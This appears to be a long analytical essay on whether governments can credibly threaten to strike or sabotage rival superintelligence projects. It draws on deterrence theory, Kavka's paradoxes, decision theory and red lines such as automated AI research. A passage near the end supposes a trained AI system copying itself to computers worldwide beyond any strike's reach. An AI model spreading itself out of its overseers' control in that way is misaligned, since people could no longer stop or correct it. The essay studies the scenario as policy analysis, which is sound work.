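Snyder and Borghard also explain why audience costs are so rare. Leaders seldom threaten anything clearly enough for voters to notice if they back down. They speak of grave consequences and leave the time, place and method open. When they issue a plain ultimatum, they have almost always already decided to fight. Voters care more about how a policy turns out than about whether it matches an earlier speech. Foreign leaders, especially authoritarian ones, tend to see a democracy as a single actor with a fixed character, and may not consider that its president fears losing the next election.

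The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying great-power crises that involved a democracy and ended without war. According to Branislav Slantchev, a political scientist who defends audience-cost theory, Trachtenberg claims that opponents ignored such commitments even when leaders made them, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev replies that part of this criticism does not apply, because the theory does not include the claim that democracies can create audience costs more easily than other states. Leaders' habit of leaving themselves loopholes might also show that they fear the cost of backing down without one.

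Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated each country's audience costs from its behavior in disputes, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*. They found that larger costs make a country start more disputes, because it expects its opponents to give way. They also found that larger costs everywhere would mean more peace overall, because they discourage opponents from starting disputes. If that holds for AI, leaders who could make it hard for themselves to back down over datacenters might start more disputes about them, and their rivals might build fewer.

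Audience costs seem to add little credibility to a declaration about AI. In a dispute over a datacenter, a president would have unusually good excuses for backing down. He could say that new intelligence suggested the datacenter was used for weather forecasting, or that the rival had agreed to a pause. Snyder and Borghard cite a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs were much smaller when the president could point to new information. Research on audience costs also mostly concerns threats that leaders make during a crisis, whereas a coalition would publish its red line years before anybody crossed it. By then a different president might be in office, and voters would probably blame him less for dropping a predecessor's promise.

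### Whether past conduct counts

A government without a reliable audience at home might still build a reputation abroad by carrying out its declared response against the first offender, so that others believe it. The German economist Reinhard Selten identified a problem with this idea in *The Chain Store Paradox*, a 1974 working paper published as an article in 1978.

A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each, in turn. If the competitor stays out, it earns 1 and the store earns 5 in that town. If it enters, the store can share the market, and each earns 2, or start a price war, and both earn nothing. In the twentieth town the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market, and the competitor will enter whatever happened before. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot deter anyone, so the store shares there too. The same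 reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter. Selten found this disturbing because fighting the first few competitors to scare off the rest still seemed to him the more plausible way to behave.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about the store's motives is enough to restore deterrence. In their model, a competitor gains 0.5 by entering if the store gives way and loses 0.5 if it fights, so in a single town it stays out only if it thinks a fight is at least 50% likely. If competitors think there is a 10% chance that the store enjoys price wars, even an ordinary store that doesn't enjoy them would fight any early competitor, because giving way once would reveal that it is ordinary and lead every later competitor to enter. The competitors foresee this, so the first 17 of 20 stay out. The eighteenth enters, because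 an ordinary store with only two towns left to protect would fight only a third of the time. Even if the chance that the store enjoys price wars were one in a thousand, the first 11 would stay out.

A coalition that faced 20 possible AI projects one after another could benefit from the same doubt. With many later projects to discourage, it could deter a rival that was merely unsure whether the coalition feared extinction. There may not be such a long series of superintelligence projects, though, because few governments can afford one, and one that succeeded might leave the coalition with no later challengers to deter. A rival would then have less reason to think the coalition would strike to protect its reputation, so the coalition would have to be willing to strike because of the project itself.

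Historians and political scientists have also studied whether governments pay attention to each other's records. In an article in *International Security*, Daryl Press of Dartmouth College argues that relative military strength decided how seriously German leaders took warnings from London and Paris in the crises of the 1930s. They gave the warnings weight while the Allies were stronger and discounted them as the advantage moved to Germany. They paid little attention to whether the Allies had kept earlier promises. In his book *Calculating Credibility* (2005), which Dartmouth's news office quoted in 2014, Press writes that opponents in a crisis will believe a country that has the power and an interest to carry out its threat, even if it has bluffed before. The American Conservative, in *The Politics of "Credibility"*, points to an odd finding from the same book, that leaders who ignore their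 enemies' records still work hard to protect their own because they assume the enemy is keeping track.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that Press looked for the effect of reputation too late, during crises. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already absorbed an opponent's past conduct into their view of its interests, so they discuss those interests and rarely mention the past conduct. The effect of a bad record should appear earlier, in whether anyone starts a dispute. Before Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over a colonial question and not fight. A historian reading only the papers written after the invasion began would have found no direct sign that Britain's record had played a part.

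Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested whether a country's record in past disputes affects how likely it is to be challenged, using data on 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001. After allowing for how often each country got into disputes, they found that one that had yielded without fighting the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Countries that had taken no part in the earlier dispute were also about 60% more likely to challenge the one that yielded. A country with no military victory in the past ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

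Yielding could partly reflect a weakness that the data do not capture and that would have attracted challengers anyway. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reduce this worry by also comparing each pair of countries only with itself over time, and the effect remains. That seems enough to reject the view that a country's record does not matter, although a doubled chance of a challenge is still small when challenges are rare.

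Their results also suggest which records matter. A country that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year, while yielding over other matters had a far smaller effect that could have been chance. So a rival may learn little about how a coalition would act over datacenters from how it acted in a border dispute. It would learn more from how the coalition handled an earlier breach of the AI agreement, such as a member hiding a few thousand chips. Replacing the leader did not clear a country's record, so a new president who drops his predecessor's declaration may escape blame at home but still give rivals less reason to believe his country's next one.

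### Commitments the other side can see

A commitment changes a rival's behavior only if the rival knows about it. Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) that even a slight chance of misreading the other side's choice can remove the whole benefit of committing. Huck and Müller tested this in a game played for money in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998). The game was abstract, but it fits a coalition that decides whether to commit to a strike and a rival that then decides whether to build. The payoffs below are in German marks, with the coalition's first.

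| | Rival stays out | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition commits | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Coalition does not commit | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the rival sees the coalition's choice perfectly, it stays out when the coalition commits and builds when the coalition does not. The coalition's payoff is then 4.80 if it commits and 3.20 if it does not, so it commits.

Suppose the rival relies on an intelligence report that is wrong 1% of the time. If it is certain that the coalition has committed, it will treat any report to the contrary as an error and stay out anyway. But a coalition that knows this can earn 6.40 by not committing. The rival can work that out too, so it can't be certain that the coalition has committed. In the only stable outcome where each side makes a definite choice, the coalition does not commit and the rival builds.

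The economists Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens objected in 1997 that the two sides can randomize their choices. Suppose the coalition commits 99% of the time. A report that it has not committed is then equally likely to be a mistake or the truth, so the rival has to take it seriously. If the rival responds to such reports by building about half the time, the coalition has nothing to gain by committing less often. The result is close to the one with perfect information, and gets closer as the reports become more accurate.

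Huck and Müller had 120 economics students in Berlin play the game for five rounds, with 20 pairs at each level of signal accuracy, and no student met the same opponent twice. When the second player saw the first player's choice perfectly, 15 of the 20 first players committed in the first round and 14 did in the last. Between the first and last rounds, the number who committed rose from 13 to 19 with a 1% error rate and from 7 to 14 with a 10% error rate. By the last round, second players mostly trusted the signal, even at the 10% error rate.

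So commitment kept most of its value once the students had some practice, contrary to Bagwell's prediction. But a government deciding whether to strike a datacenter gets no practice rounds, and in the first round with a 10% error rate, only 7 of 20 players thought committing was worthwhile. *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage* (Oechssler and Schlag, 2001) also gives some support to Bagwell. It models many ways in which players might learn or evolve, and almost all of them allow the outcome in which the first mover has no advantage.

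Rivals can see some AI commitments more easily than others. They can read a treaty, watch a legislature vote for it and count the bombers at an airbase by satellite. The early steps of the MAIM ladder are much harder to see, because espionage and cyberattack depend on secrecy. A government can say that it is able to sabotage a rival's project, but it can't easily prove this without losing some of that ability, because revealing how it had broken into a datacenter would show the rival what to repair. Sabotaging a less important project might persuade the rival, but it would start the conflict that the threat was meant to avoid.

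### Messages in private

Most theories of credibility hold that public statements are more believable, because an audience can punish a public bluff. Trager's account of the German message to Russia in 1876 shows that a private statement can also be informative if sending it carries a risk that a bluffer would avoid. Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) explains credibility without any such risk. Governments deal with one another repeatedly, and one caught bluffing will find it harder to be believed next time. A government that wants its word to remain useful therefore won't bluff unless the temptation is very strong.

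Suppose a government would gain 20 from a successful bluff but lose 100 if caught, because it would no longer be believed in later disputes that its word might have settled. If it thinks the chance of getting caught is 10%, the bluff is worth 18 − 10 = 8 on average, so it bluffs. At 20%, the bluff is worth 16 − 20 = −4, so it tells the truth. In the second case, an opponent that knows these numbers can take a private warning seriously even though no voter hears it. Reputation makes warnings most believable between governments that expect many more disputes, as Washington and Beijing do. A government that believed superintelligence would soon end all disputes, in its favor or to everyone's loss, would have less reason to protect its reputation.

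Private messages also make it easier for the other side to give in. An explicit public threat of force can engage the pride of both the government that receives it and the one that makes it. A leader who shelves a datacenter after a private conversation can say it was over budget, but that explanation would not be convincing a week after a televised ultimatum.

A private message reaches only the people the sender thought of telling. Washington and Beijing could warn each other this way, but Yudkowsky wants every government and company to know the rule in advance, including ones the coalition does not yet suspect. That requires publishing the rule.

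### Responses that nobody has to choose

All these methods leave the final decision to a leader who may lose his nerve. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), on which Schelling advised, made famous the idea of an automatic response. In the film, a Soviet computer will destroy humanity if it detects a nuclear attack, and no human can stop it. The machine deters nobody because the Soviet leaders have not yet announced it when an American bomber sets out.

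Reiter argues that no state has given a computer this power. He concludes that the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often described as a real doomsday machine, did not allow computers to start a nuclear war. Leaders keep the choice because machines make mistakes, and an automatic response to AI projects would have many chances to make them. If it struck datacenters whenever satellites detected a certain amount of heat and power use, it would eventually hit one that was running a bank's systems instead of an AI project.

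Governments are more willing to automate responses that they can undo. A treaty could cut off chip sales to any country that turned inspectors away, and members could resume sales a month later if they had made a mistake. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless somebody regularly renews their license, so that refusing to renew would be enough to shut a project down. A rival could easily believe such a threat, but it would work only if the rival used those chips.

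Schelling also described a way to make a threat credible without fully automating it, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A government that would never choose a nuclear war might still take steps that could lead to one by accident. Suppose a war would do each side 10,000 units of harm, while the project would benefit the rival by 100 and harm the declarer by 300. The declarer would not deliberately start a war to stop the project, but it could send aircraft to patrol near the datacenter, where a collision or a nervous pilot might start one. If the risk of war is 2%, each side expects to lose 200 from it. The declarer would accept that to stop the project, but the rival would not accept it to keep the project. Any risk between 1% and 3% has the same effect.

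The rival has to believe the risk is real, though, and Reiter gives it reason to doubt that. He finds that states have almost never slid into war by accident since 1945, that they never deliberately create such risks to gain an advantage, and that fear of such a slide has almost never made an opponent give way. He also considers the Cold War's major crises, including the Cuban missile crisis, much less dangerous than most people believe. A rival that estimated the risk at 0.1% would expect to lose only 10 and would keep building. Other scholars read those crises differently, and a government may hesitate to act on the view that the risk is small when being wrong means a nuclear war.

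Reiter finds Schelling's other methods of tying hands no more effective. A tripwire is a small force that cannot stop an attack but whose deaths would pull its home country into the war. Many people believe the American troops in West Berlin were one. An AI treaty might create something similar by posting foreign inspectors at each supervised datacenter, so that a government could not seize the chips without first expelling or harming them. Reiter thinks opponents often doubt that a few deaths would force a country to fight. He also finds that Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon each pretended to be mad and that none of them gained by it. Yudkowsky's coalition would really be afraid, but a rival that considers superintelligence harmless might think it was pretending too.

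### Who is speaking

Yudkowsky, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Stokes command no armed forces. When they write that governments should strike or sabotage a project, a rival learns what some influential Americans would like their government to do. If one of them later takes charge of policy or persuades those who do, the rival will have had some notice. Until then, their statements barely raise q, and nobody incurs an audience cost if the US government ignores them. A foreign government might also mistake a well-connected think tank's report for official policy and start preparing for an attack that no official has approved.

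As of early December 2026, no government seems to have declared publicly that it would use force to stop another country's AI project. The main proposals all treat such a declaration as not yet made. A government could have warned a rival privately, and Hendrycks and colleagues would say that rivals should expect sabotage in any case.

The United States has not even said how it would respond to attacks on its own AI companies, which ought to be easier to declare. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve the security of AI systems, and a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage came out as most important. They warn that without a declared response, adversaries may reasonably think such attacks carry an acceptable risk. The United States might then end up retaliating anyway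 and face the consequences of escalation without having prevented the attack.

Gekker and colleagues also argue that independent researchers can propose how severe the response to each kind of attack should be, map the existing legal powers and study how adversaries would read different statements. Only senior officials can turn this work into policy, by bringing together the National Security Council, the State Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon and others, and at the time of writing no office was in charge of doing so. The result would be a detailed, largely secret document to guide the government's own decisions and a short, deliberately vague public one. The public version would leave a future president the kind of loophole that Reiter expects, which would give rivals less reason to believe it.

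A coalition must also decide who may order the response. Suppose five members must all agree before anyone strikes, and each is 90% likely to agree, independently of the others. The chance of a strike is then 0.9^5, or about 59%. With ten members it is about 35%, which is below the 40% threshold of the first rival in the earlier game. If any one member may act alone, as each state may under MAIM, the chance is close to 100%, but it also becomes more likely that someone strikes a datacenter the others consider harmless. Yudkowsky's treaty would have to specify how many members must agree, and that number would probably affect whether a government considering defiance believes the threat.

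## Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

A rival may build despite a declaration, whether or not it believes the threat. In the earlier game, the calm declarer then loses 120 if it tolerates the project and 200 if it responds, so it does worse by keeping its word. A rational government would have known this when it made the threat, so it is hard to see how it could have meant it. Philosophers debated this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind.

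### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considered a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Gregory Kavka, an American philosopher, called this a Special Deterrent Situation if it meets four conditions:

1. The defender probably has to intend the retaliation, which would harm innocent people, because the other side would see through a bluff.
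2. The intention would very probably prevent the attack, which would be extremely harmful and unjust.
3. The attack and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the attack or less.
4. If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka added the moral assumption that, when the stakes are this high, a person should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided it carries at most a small risk of his doing something inherently evil. He worded the assumption so that even people who think deliberately killing the innocent is always wrong could accept it.

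Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack and the retaliation would each kill 100 million people, and that a sincere intention to retaliate cuts the chance of an attack from 50% to 1%. The expected death toll is then 50 million without the intention and 2 million with it, even if the defender retaliates after every attack. So the defender ought to form the intention, although acting on it would be wrong. This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong.

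His next paradox is that a rational and good person can't form the intention to retaliate. Such a person knows that after an attack he would have conclusive reasons not to. If those reasons don't move him, he isn't good, and if he accepts them and is still disposed to retaliate, he isn't rational. He can pledge to retaliate, but that is only trying to form the intention. A vengeful person could form it without this difficulty.

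So the good person ought to try to corrupt himself, perhaps by entering a reeducation program that would make him vengeful. By the same argument, a leader who is already vengeful ought not to reform. Kavka thought we would most admire a person who sincerely tried to corrupt himself and failed.

He expected few real cases to meet all four conditions, because bluffing usually has a fair chance of working. But he noted that a group that makes decisions together may bluff badly, and a coalition of governments would have to hide its doubts about bombing a datacenter from the spies and journalists who follow its meetings.

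### Drinking the toxin

In 1983 Kavka published a puzzle that raises the same difficulty without the moral question. An eccentric billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He can tell what she really intends, and he will pay her before the time comes to drink. She can keep the money even if she doesn't drink it.

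In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a woman is offered a million dollars if she intends tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make her ill for a day. She would gladly accept the illness for the money. But by tomorrow she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. Since she knows this tonight, Kavka thinks she can't intend to drink, so she doesn't get the money. A government has the same problem when it tries to deter an act by threatening a response that would also harm itself. If the act happens anyway, deterrence has already failed, and responding will only harm the government. By the same reasoning, a government that knows this in advance can't intend to respond.

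David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, argued in 1984 that carrying out a failed threat can be rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) traces the argument to cases where people do best by intending an act that they would do better not to perform. Gauthier held that if it was rational to form the intention, it is rational to act on it. Suppose the calm declarer's sincere threat would deter nine rivals out of ten. The declarer then loses 200 in one case out of ten, or 20 on average, whereas a declarer that everyone expects to back down loses 120 every time. Gauthier would say that the calm declarer has the lower average loss only because it is the kind of government that responds when its threat fails.

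In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), the American philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kavka that forming the intention to retaliate can be right, but denied that this makes the retaliation right. He treated the two as separate acts on different days. On his view, the declarer is right to commit itself when doing so cuts its average loss from 120 to 20, but wrong to retaliate once the threat has failed, because it then loses 200 instead of 120. Gauthier thought it inconsistent to accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because the two judgments are about different acts. He did think it sad that the right act might cause the wrong one.

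The British philosopher Derek Parfit took a similar position in *Reasons and Persons*, also from 1984, using a story he adapted from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational and tells the robber to go ahead. Since threats no longer influence him, the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, even though the man's actions under its influence are not. A government could do something similar by giving control of its bombers to a commander who would strike whatever the consequences, but if the threat failed, a reckless commander would be in charge during a crisis.

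Gauthier thought it absurd for rational people to have to outwit their own rationality, and *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) uses Kavka's toxin puzzle to argue the point. Suppose the woman could convince the billionaire by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning. She would accept the bad night and the illness for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that simply deciding to drink must then be better, since it brings the same money without the night on the couch. A defender of Kavka can agree that this would be better and still doubt that she can decide to drink.

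By 1994, though, Gauthier had given up part of his defense of threats. He now thought a person should keep a commitment only if she will end up better off than if she had never made it. By this test the woman should keep hers, since she ends up a million dollars richer and is ill for a day. In his example of a threat, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One wants to stop helping, and the other threatens to let the lane fall apart if he does. If he stops anyway and she carries out the threat, she has no usable lane. Without the threat, she would have maintained the lane alone and still been able to use it. Carrying out any single failed threat leaves the person who made it worse off in this way, unless she misjudged the costs.

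On Gauthier's later view, a general policy of making threats can be rational. A firm that starts a price war with anyone who undercuts it may lose money on one war and still profit overall because the policy deters other competitors. But Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain. If a government has gained 500 from its reputation for keeping its threats, it can rationally carry out a strike that loses it 200, but not one that will start a nuclear war and lose it 10,000. It therefore can't sincerely threaten the second strike either. On this view, a government that could tolerate a rival's AI project can't sincerely threaten nuclear war over it.

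### Choosing by policy

Yudkowsky has approached the same problem through decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory*, which he published with Nate Soares in 2017, starts from the fact that people often predict what someone will do by working out how she thinks. An agent who follows the theory asks which decision would lead to the best outcome if her way of thinking produced it, counting the effect on everyone who predicts her. She would drink the toxin, because the billionaire pays only people whose thinking leads them to drink. She would also carry out a failed threat if rivals predict her well and the policy benefits her on average. This is close to Gauthier's 1984 view, because she calculates that average as if she did not yet know that the threat had failed.

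The philosopher William MacAskill criticized this feature in 2019 with an example in which an agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but it holds a bomb if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take the right-hand one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she tells the agent in a note that she foresaw the right-hand choice and put the bomb on the left. A follower of functional decision theory still takes the left-hand box and burns to death, because people who choose that way almost always save $100. MacAskill thinks this is plainly the wrong choice for someone who can see the bomb. Similarly, a government whose threat has just failed can see that it is in the tenth case and that responding will leave it a further 80 worse off.

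Defenders of functional decision theory reply that if someone would make an exception whenever she saw the bomb, the predictor will put it there. This reply is somewhat persuasive when the predictor is near-perfect, but governments predict each other badly. A rival judges a president from speeches, budgets and aircraft, and its estimate may be the same whether or not he would actually go through with a strike. If so, his private willingness to strike deters nobody, and even a follower of functional decision theory would back down.

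The theory also affects the side that receives the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a secret that would cost her and her victim a million dollars each if it came out. She demands $1,000 and approaches only people who she predicts will pay, so she never contacts someone who would always refuse. A rival that reasoned this way would ignore threats on principle. If the declarer also carried out its threats on principle, the two would end up in the conflict that both policies were meant to prevent.

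A rival gains nothing by ignoring a warning on principle if the coalition would bomb the datacenter even when it expects the warning to fail. Being known as stubborn won't prevent the bombing, so the rival has good reason to find out whether the coalition's fear is real.

### Whether threatening is as bad as doing

Kavka's Wrongful Intentions Principle has strong support in ordinary cases. His example is a man who resolves to kill his neighbor if the neighbor insults him again. If the neighbor happens to stay polite, the man is still about as bad as if he had carried out the killing. The philosopher Anthony Kenny used the principle to argue that nuclear deterrence is immoral because it involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people.

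Kavka replied that an intention formed to deter is unusual. The man in the example wants to kill his neighbor if insulted, while the deterring government may have no wish to retaliate and forms the intention so that it won't have to. The intention also affects other people even if nobody acts on it, and Kavka thought a moral judgment has to count those effects. But he also rejected the opposite extreme, that only consequences matter, because it leaves out much of what people believe about good character.

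Lewis applied this to the crews of American missile silos. If they really intended useless revenge, he wrote, they would be both benefactors of their country and monsters, and he saw no need for a single verdict on them. He could not excuse that the missiles would mostly hit people who had no say in their government's decision to attack. An airstrike on a datacenter would kill far fewer people, but they would include guards and electricians who had no say either.

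Yudkowsky addresses the same question by contrasting Heinlein and Orwell. Suppose a declaration has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a strike that kills 50 people. As Yudkowsky reads them, Orwell would think this much better than a policy of striking every time, while Heinlein would give the government little credit if the other side gave way. Yudkowsky leans toward Heinlein and, like Kenny, ties the morality of a threat closely to the morality of carrying it out. But Kenny concludes that governments must give up the nuclear threat, while Yudkowsky thinks the airstrike would be justified and that its advocates should therefore say so openly.

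Yudkowsky's position seems the more honest basis for a public declaration. If a coalition's voters would be horrified by the strike, they have not really agreed to the policy, and a rival that reads their newspapers will probably notice. Kavka's argument still matters for threats that nobody could justify carrying out.

### The commitment trap

Governments rarely decide in advance what to do if a threat fails, and a leader who never meant to carry out the threat may then feel obliged to do so. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, calls this the commitment trap. He was writing about the American policy of hinting at nuclear retaliation for chemical or biological attacks. He argued that such a threat is credible because the president's reputation would suffer if he did nothing, and that this risk to his reputation also makes the president more likely to use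 nuclear weapons when he would otherwise have chosen not to.

His main example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, which it was already doing. When American intelligence found the missiles in October, Kennedy felt that he had to act. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers. He then announced a naval blockade and, in the same speech, threatened full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba. If one had been launched by accident, he would have been under the same pressure to carry out his threat, with far more at stake.

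In the earlier game, the penalty that makes a calm declarer's threat credible also creates the trap. If the threat fails, the penalty pushes the declarer to respond to a project it would have tolerated had it said nothing.

Deliberate vagueness is one remedy. A declarer that has spoken only of serious consequences faces a smaller penalty for backing down, so it may still be free to do nothing. A rival that sees this will find the threat less credible, though vagueness can still deter a rival that isn't sure how large the penalty is. But as Sagan points out, a hint deters only as far as the other side thinks the declarer might follow through, and the pressure that makes following through likely also creates the trap.

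Vagueness is also hard to maintain. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the first President Bush privately ruled out nuclear retaliation but left Saddam Hussein uncertain. Bush and his advisers later described the decision in their memoirs, so a president who wants the same effect now may have to threaten more explicitly. Officials also go further than their instructions. In 1998 the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction, although the policy was only that they might be.

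Later survey evidence gives the trap less support. In an experiment about a president who fails to deter a North Korean chemical attack, respondents didn't punish him for backing down from an ambiguous nuclear threat, and they disapproved more of a nuclear strike than of a bluff. This suggests voters would not push a president into the trap, but he could still feel the pressure Kennedy felt, which came largely from what Kennedy thought Moscow and America's allies would conclude. Bombing a datacenter with conventional weapons would not break the nuclear taboo, so voters might object less to the strike and more to the bluff.

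Sagan's own remedy was to make a smaller threat plainly. He wanted the United States to promise a devastating conventional response, which it would be willing to carry out, and he accepted that this would deter somewhat less. A government that doubted it would ever bomb a datacenter could similarly promise to cut off the builder's supply of chips. Yudkowsky also wants a plain threat, but of airstrikes. A later president who thought the danger small would inherit a commitment he had never wanted, and a dispute over one datacenter could push him into a strike he thought pointless.

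### When the response can still prevent the harm

Under Kavka's fourth condition, the country has already been attacked, and retaliating would save too few people, if any, to justify the killing. A rival that starts an AI project has crossed the line but hasn't yet hurt anyone, so a coalition that believes the finished system might kill everybody still has its most important reason to strike.

On the earlier figures, a coalition that puts the risk of extinction above 1.2% wants to carry out a strike that is certain to work, both before and after its declaration has failed. The coalition wouldn't need to corrupt itself, and Lewis and Gauthier would not disagree about whether it should carry out the threat.

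Lewis thought that even nuclear deterrence escaped the paradox for a related reason. After an attack, a president would not know how much of his country survived or whether a counterattack might still protect it. So his intention could be to retaliate only if that seemed likely to help, and Lewis thought this would be enough to deter any enemy. A coalition could adopt the same rule for strikes on datacenters, since a builder has good reason to fear a strike that the coalition thinks useful.

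The paradox returns as the strike becomes less likely to work. If the coalition puts the risk at 5%, it wants to strike only if it has at least a 24% chance of stopping the project. If the system has already copied itself to computers around the world, destroying the original datacenter would only punish, and the coalition is back in Kavka's situation. But the coalition may not know this. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the system is still confined to one site and that a strike would destroy it there, a strike is still worthwhile. MAIM's last step, threatening things unrelated to AI, has the same problem, because carrying out the threat would punish without stopping anything.

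If a rival knows the coalition will strike only while a strike can still help, it has a reason to hurry, or to hide the project until a strike would come too late. To prevent this, the coalition would have to draw its red line at an early stage of the project, when the datacenter is still harmless and some coalition members will doubt that it is worth a war.

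## Where the line is drawn and whether a crossing can be seen

A coalition that wants its strike to come in time has to draw its red line well before the danger, and then has to notice when somebody crosses it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) judges the MAIM proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Three of its conditions concern the red line:

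1. Nobody can commit the forbidden act without crossing the line.
2. The side making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly to the other side.

The remaining four concern whether the declarer is able and willing to respond, how large the penalty is, and whether the other side weighs costs at all.

A customs post on a river's only bridge is a good line against smugglers' trucks because every truck has to cross there, the officers see each one, and a sign tells drivers where to stop. If someone builds a second bridge upstream, the officers can still see their own bridge and drivers can still read the sign, but smugglers can avoid the post.

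The line also has to leave rivals enough time to detect an attempt to cross it and stop that attempt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls this limit breakout time, which here means the time a country would need to advance secretly from a permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. Suppose a country would need six months. If the coalition's spies notice after three months, its members take two months to agree, and the strike takes two weeks to prepare, the coalition has two weeks to spare. If better methods cut the breakout time to three months, the same coalition is ten weeks too late.

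Governments can improve their odds of detecting a violation in time by monitoring more closely or by making breakout slower. The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly reconnaissance planes over one another's territory. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its members to scrap existing warships, and countries could similarly dismantle datacenters so that a country that cheated would start with less computing power.

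### Getting around a line

A rival can approach a line in steps too small to be worth a fight, a tactic known as salami slicing. In the earlier game, a frightened declarer expects harm of 300 from the finished project and loses 200 by responding, so it would respond to the whole project. Suppose the rival divides the project into ten steps that each do the declarer 30 units of harm, and that a response can prevent the current step and later ones but not undo earlier ones. At the first step, responding prevents 30 units of harm if the rival meant to stop there and 300 if it meant to finish, so responding is worthwhile only if the declarer thinks the rival is more than 63% likely to finish. At the fourth step, the figure is 94%. From the fifth step on, less than 200 of the harm is still preventable, so the declarer does better to give up even if it is certain the rival will finish.

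The rival therefore has a strong incentive to make each step look like the previous one. A declarer could announce that it will treat any step as the whole project, but it would then have to risk a war over something that looks trivial.

A rival can also obey the line exactly and make progress elsewhere. In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. Iran kept its stock below that amount while installing thousands more centrifuges, which reduced the time it would need to make a bomb if it decided to cross the line.

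The opposite tactic is the fait accompli, where the rival finishes the whole act before anyone can respond. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with soldiers who wore no insignia, and controlled the peninsula while other governments were still working out whose soldiers they were. The declarer can then no longer deter the act and has to compel the rival to give something back. With AI that may be impossible, because a rival can copy a trained model to other computers in minutes or hours, and nobody could be sure of having destroyed every copy.

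### Fully automated AI research

Hendrycks's example of a red line for MAIM is an intelligence recursion. He expects it to take months and thinks rivals could notice and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish an intelligence recursion from AI-assisted research, in which people still take part.

A recursion would be hard to recognize from outside. A datacenter full of AI researchers has much the same power use and heat output as one that answers customers' questions, so a foreign government would need spies or intercepted messages to tell them apart. It might also find out too late. MIRI considers the start of a recursion about the latest point at which anyone could react, since the same systems that write ordinary software one week could be designing a weapon against a nuclear arsenal soon afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most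 projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. They would want an earlier line if it took only weeks, as some researchers think plausible.

The bigger difficulty in 2026 is that the line has no definite location. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. MIRI warned in 2025 that this change would be gradual, with each new model speeding researchers up a little more, so no single step would obviously count as a crossing.

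Research could speed up a great deal before the red line is crossed. If AI systems do a fraction f of the research work and take almost no time over it, research goes about 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast when they do half the work and ten times as fast when they do 90%. Ten times is the speedup in Hendrycks and colleagues' example of a recursion. A laboratory could reach it with people still doing a tenth of the work, which would count as AI-assisted research and leave the red line uncrossed. In practice the speedup would be smaller, because experiments take time whoever designs them. But a government that wanted to stay on the permitted side could keep a few people in the process for as long as it liked, though this would slow the research somewhat.

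Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that no sensible government would be fooled by this, which is probably true of a project that is 99% automated. But officials would disagree about one that is 80% automated, and a coalition that has to agree before it acts needs an answer for that case.

### Dangerous capabilities

A declarer could instead forbid AI systems that can do particular dangerous things. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* names highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and automated AI research. These lines are closer to what people fear and are easy to state, but they are harder to turn into a test that both sides accept.

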